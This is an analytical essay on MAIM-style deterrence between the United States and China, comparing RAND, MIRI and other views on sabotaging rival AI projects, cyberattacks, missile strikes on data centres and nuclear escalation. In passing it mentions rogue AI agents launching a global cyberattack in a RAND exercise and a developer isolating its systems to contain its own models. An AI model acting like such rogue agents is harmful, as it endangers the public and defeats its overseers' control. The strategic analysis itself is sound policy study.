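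The RAND researchers mainly doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would have a clear threshold for attacking or intelligence reliable enough to justify a war. The researchers warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both states would have reasons to hurry and to strike early because whichever finished first might be able to block an attack altogether.

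The objection that there are hundreds of targets is strongest against missile strikes. A saboteur trying to corrupt one training run would need to get into only one project, though it might have to repeat this every few months.

Mazarr would rather make heavy retaliation certain. He wants both countries to promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, to disperse and protect their AI infrastructure, and to keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

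Both proposals give up sabotage as a way to stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks this is safe because superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, so nobody will suddenly be able to dominate everyone else. If he is wrong, a state that expects to be dominated will face a well-protected rival and have no mild way to slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

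*Against racing to AGI* describes how MAIM might reach the same point unintentionally. Developers will improve their security, perhaps by having AI systems find and fix flaws, until covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working and only missiles are left. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there, and risk a nuclear reply.

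According to Barnett and Scher, mutual sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the projects. That range is narrow, and safety work may make projects too secure to stay within it. When OpenAI isolated its training systems in 2026 to contain its own models, it probably also made those systems harder for a foreign intelligence service to reach.

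### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the institute where Barnett and Scher work, assesses the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

| Condition | Doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Ordinary progress in programming could turn into automated AI research with very little warning |
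| Rivals can monitor the red line | Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do |
| Rivals can communicate it clearly | A state can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack |
| They are able to carry out the threat | Developers can restore an earlier copy of the model, and strikes would miss much of the compute |
| They are willing to carry it out | Open attacks bring diplomatic costs and may escalate |
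| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | A delay seems minor next to lasting world dominance |
| The other state weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take unusual risks |

The victim's retaliation mainly affects whether rivals are willing to carry out their threat, because it is one of the harms they would bring on themselves. It also limits how much harm they can safely threaten. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotaging the project is denial, and attacking the state's wider economy or armed forces is punishment.

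When the prize is enormous, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to work. The RAND researchers observed that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by trying. Suppose a project costs 20 and success is worth 100. If sabotage is the only threat, the state will go ahead unless sabotage has more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. If rivals would also inflict a punishment of 50 whenever they stopped the project, a chance of just over 53 per cent would be enough to deter the state. Punishment therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also gives the victim a much stronger reason to hit back.

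Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the project. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, could steer a determined state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. These are real benefits, but a government that has paid for that protection may feel safer retaliating.

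MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation more easily and would have longer to respond. But an earlier line would cover much ordinary commerce, and a state that lost a chip factory to sabotage would probably see the sabotage as an attack on its economy rather than enforcement of a safety rule.

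### Models and exercises about AI sabotage

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. The outlook improves only in the last version, where shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI build up over time and could give both states a reason to cooperate.

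The first result follows from the choice of game. The finding on repetition is more surprising, unless a breakthrough could end the contest before anyone can punish an attack.

RAND has also published a model in which each state decides only whether to accelerate its development of AGI. That choice affects the size of a race, but the model doesn't cover how a state would respond to a ruined training run.

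Exercises with human players give some support to the prediction of constant sabotage. A MIRI essay reports on two tabletop games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly, and the result was fairly stable. Spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes had not halted development in any session the author had seen. The author admits that the sample is limited, and players with nothing real at stake may be more willing to sabotage and slower to panic than governments would be.

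In another exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Their discussions showed that officials would need to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Because no state had ordered the attack, the exercise tests misplaced blame more than MAIM.

### What nuclear weapons would change

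Nuclear weapons could limit how far retaliation escalates, because each government knows it might end in nuclear war. But they could also encourage the first attack. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safe harming the other in smaller ways. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1965, and it is now called the stability–instability paradox.

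The Kargil war began in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, when Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir. Hundreds of soldiers died, and India drove the Pakistani forces back without sending ground troops across the line. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the war and may have encouraged Pakistan to start it, but they probably helped to keep it small.

Applied to AI, the paradox predicts frequent covert sabotage and very few missile strikes, a pattern similar to the one in MIRI's tabletop games. Delaney expects something similar, with cyberattacks the most likely form of sabotage and nuclear attacks the least likely. He thinks the United States would more likely than not back down to avoid a world war. Wildeford and Delaney expect the fear of nuclear war to restrain the saboteur at a much lower level of escalation, perhaps even deterring a serious cyberattack.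 *Against racing to AGI* gives more weight to the risk that a mistake would remove the limit on escalation.

AI might also weaken the limit that nuclear deterrence places on escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. A government that believed this would expect its own deterrent to stop working once a rival finished its project, and would have a reason to take greater risks before then. The stability-instability paradox may therefore describe the early years of a race better than its last months. Delaney is more sceptical that a state's nuclear weapons could be neutralised, because it can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive even a very sophisticated attack.

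### Three attacks compared

The disagreement becomes clearer when the positions are applied to particular attacks:

| | Covert corruption of training | Acknowledged cyberattack | Missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | An early step that leaves time for talks | A clearer warning | A late step, against a state that ignored the earlier ones |
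| Wildeford and Delaney | It may fail, and the victim may not know whom to blame | It could risk a nuclear reply | The risk would probably be even greater |
| Delaney | Among China's likeliest moves | Also fairly likely, since states are used to cyberattacks | Much less likely, because China would fear fierce retaliation |
| MIRI | The developer notices and restores an earlier copy | Probably only a slowdown | Likely to miss much of the compute and may escalate |
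| *Against racing to AGI* | Harder as security improves | Harder as security improves | Possibly the only threat left, with a risk of nuclear war |

Covert corruption of AI projects could become too common. Victims of past cyber operations usually did not respond with cyber operations of their own, so a rival would have little to fear, at least until a victim decided that it had lost too much. But the threat of sabotage would do little to deter a state determined to pursue AI, because that state could hope to notice the damage and recover.

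MAIM is most likely to work when the attack is an acknowledged cyberattack. The victim knows who attacked and why, no one has to die, and the saboteur has to expect some retaliation, which should discourage it from attacking ordinary projects. A modest precedent is the 2018 operation in which the United States knocked a Russian internet propaganda company offline during the US midterm elections. President Trump confirmed the operation in 2020, and Russia is not known to have retaliated forcefully. But the company was offline only briefly, and Russia's future security did not depend on it.

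States have fired on nuclear-armed opponents without provoking a nuclear response. Iran has repeatedly launched missiles at Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers. But both attackers were already in an armed conflict with the country they hit, and neither had nuclear weapons. A peacetime missile strike by China on an American data centre, or by the United States on a Chinese one, would have no real precedent.

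The threat of such a strike is the hardest to believe. If the attacker would lose 80 from retaliation and 100 from being dominated, the strike makes sense only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, even when the attacker is certain that the project is a bid for dominance. But judging by the model of attacks on compute, a single strike is unlikely to stop the project, and each further strike would give the victim a new reason to retaliate.
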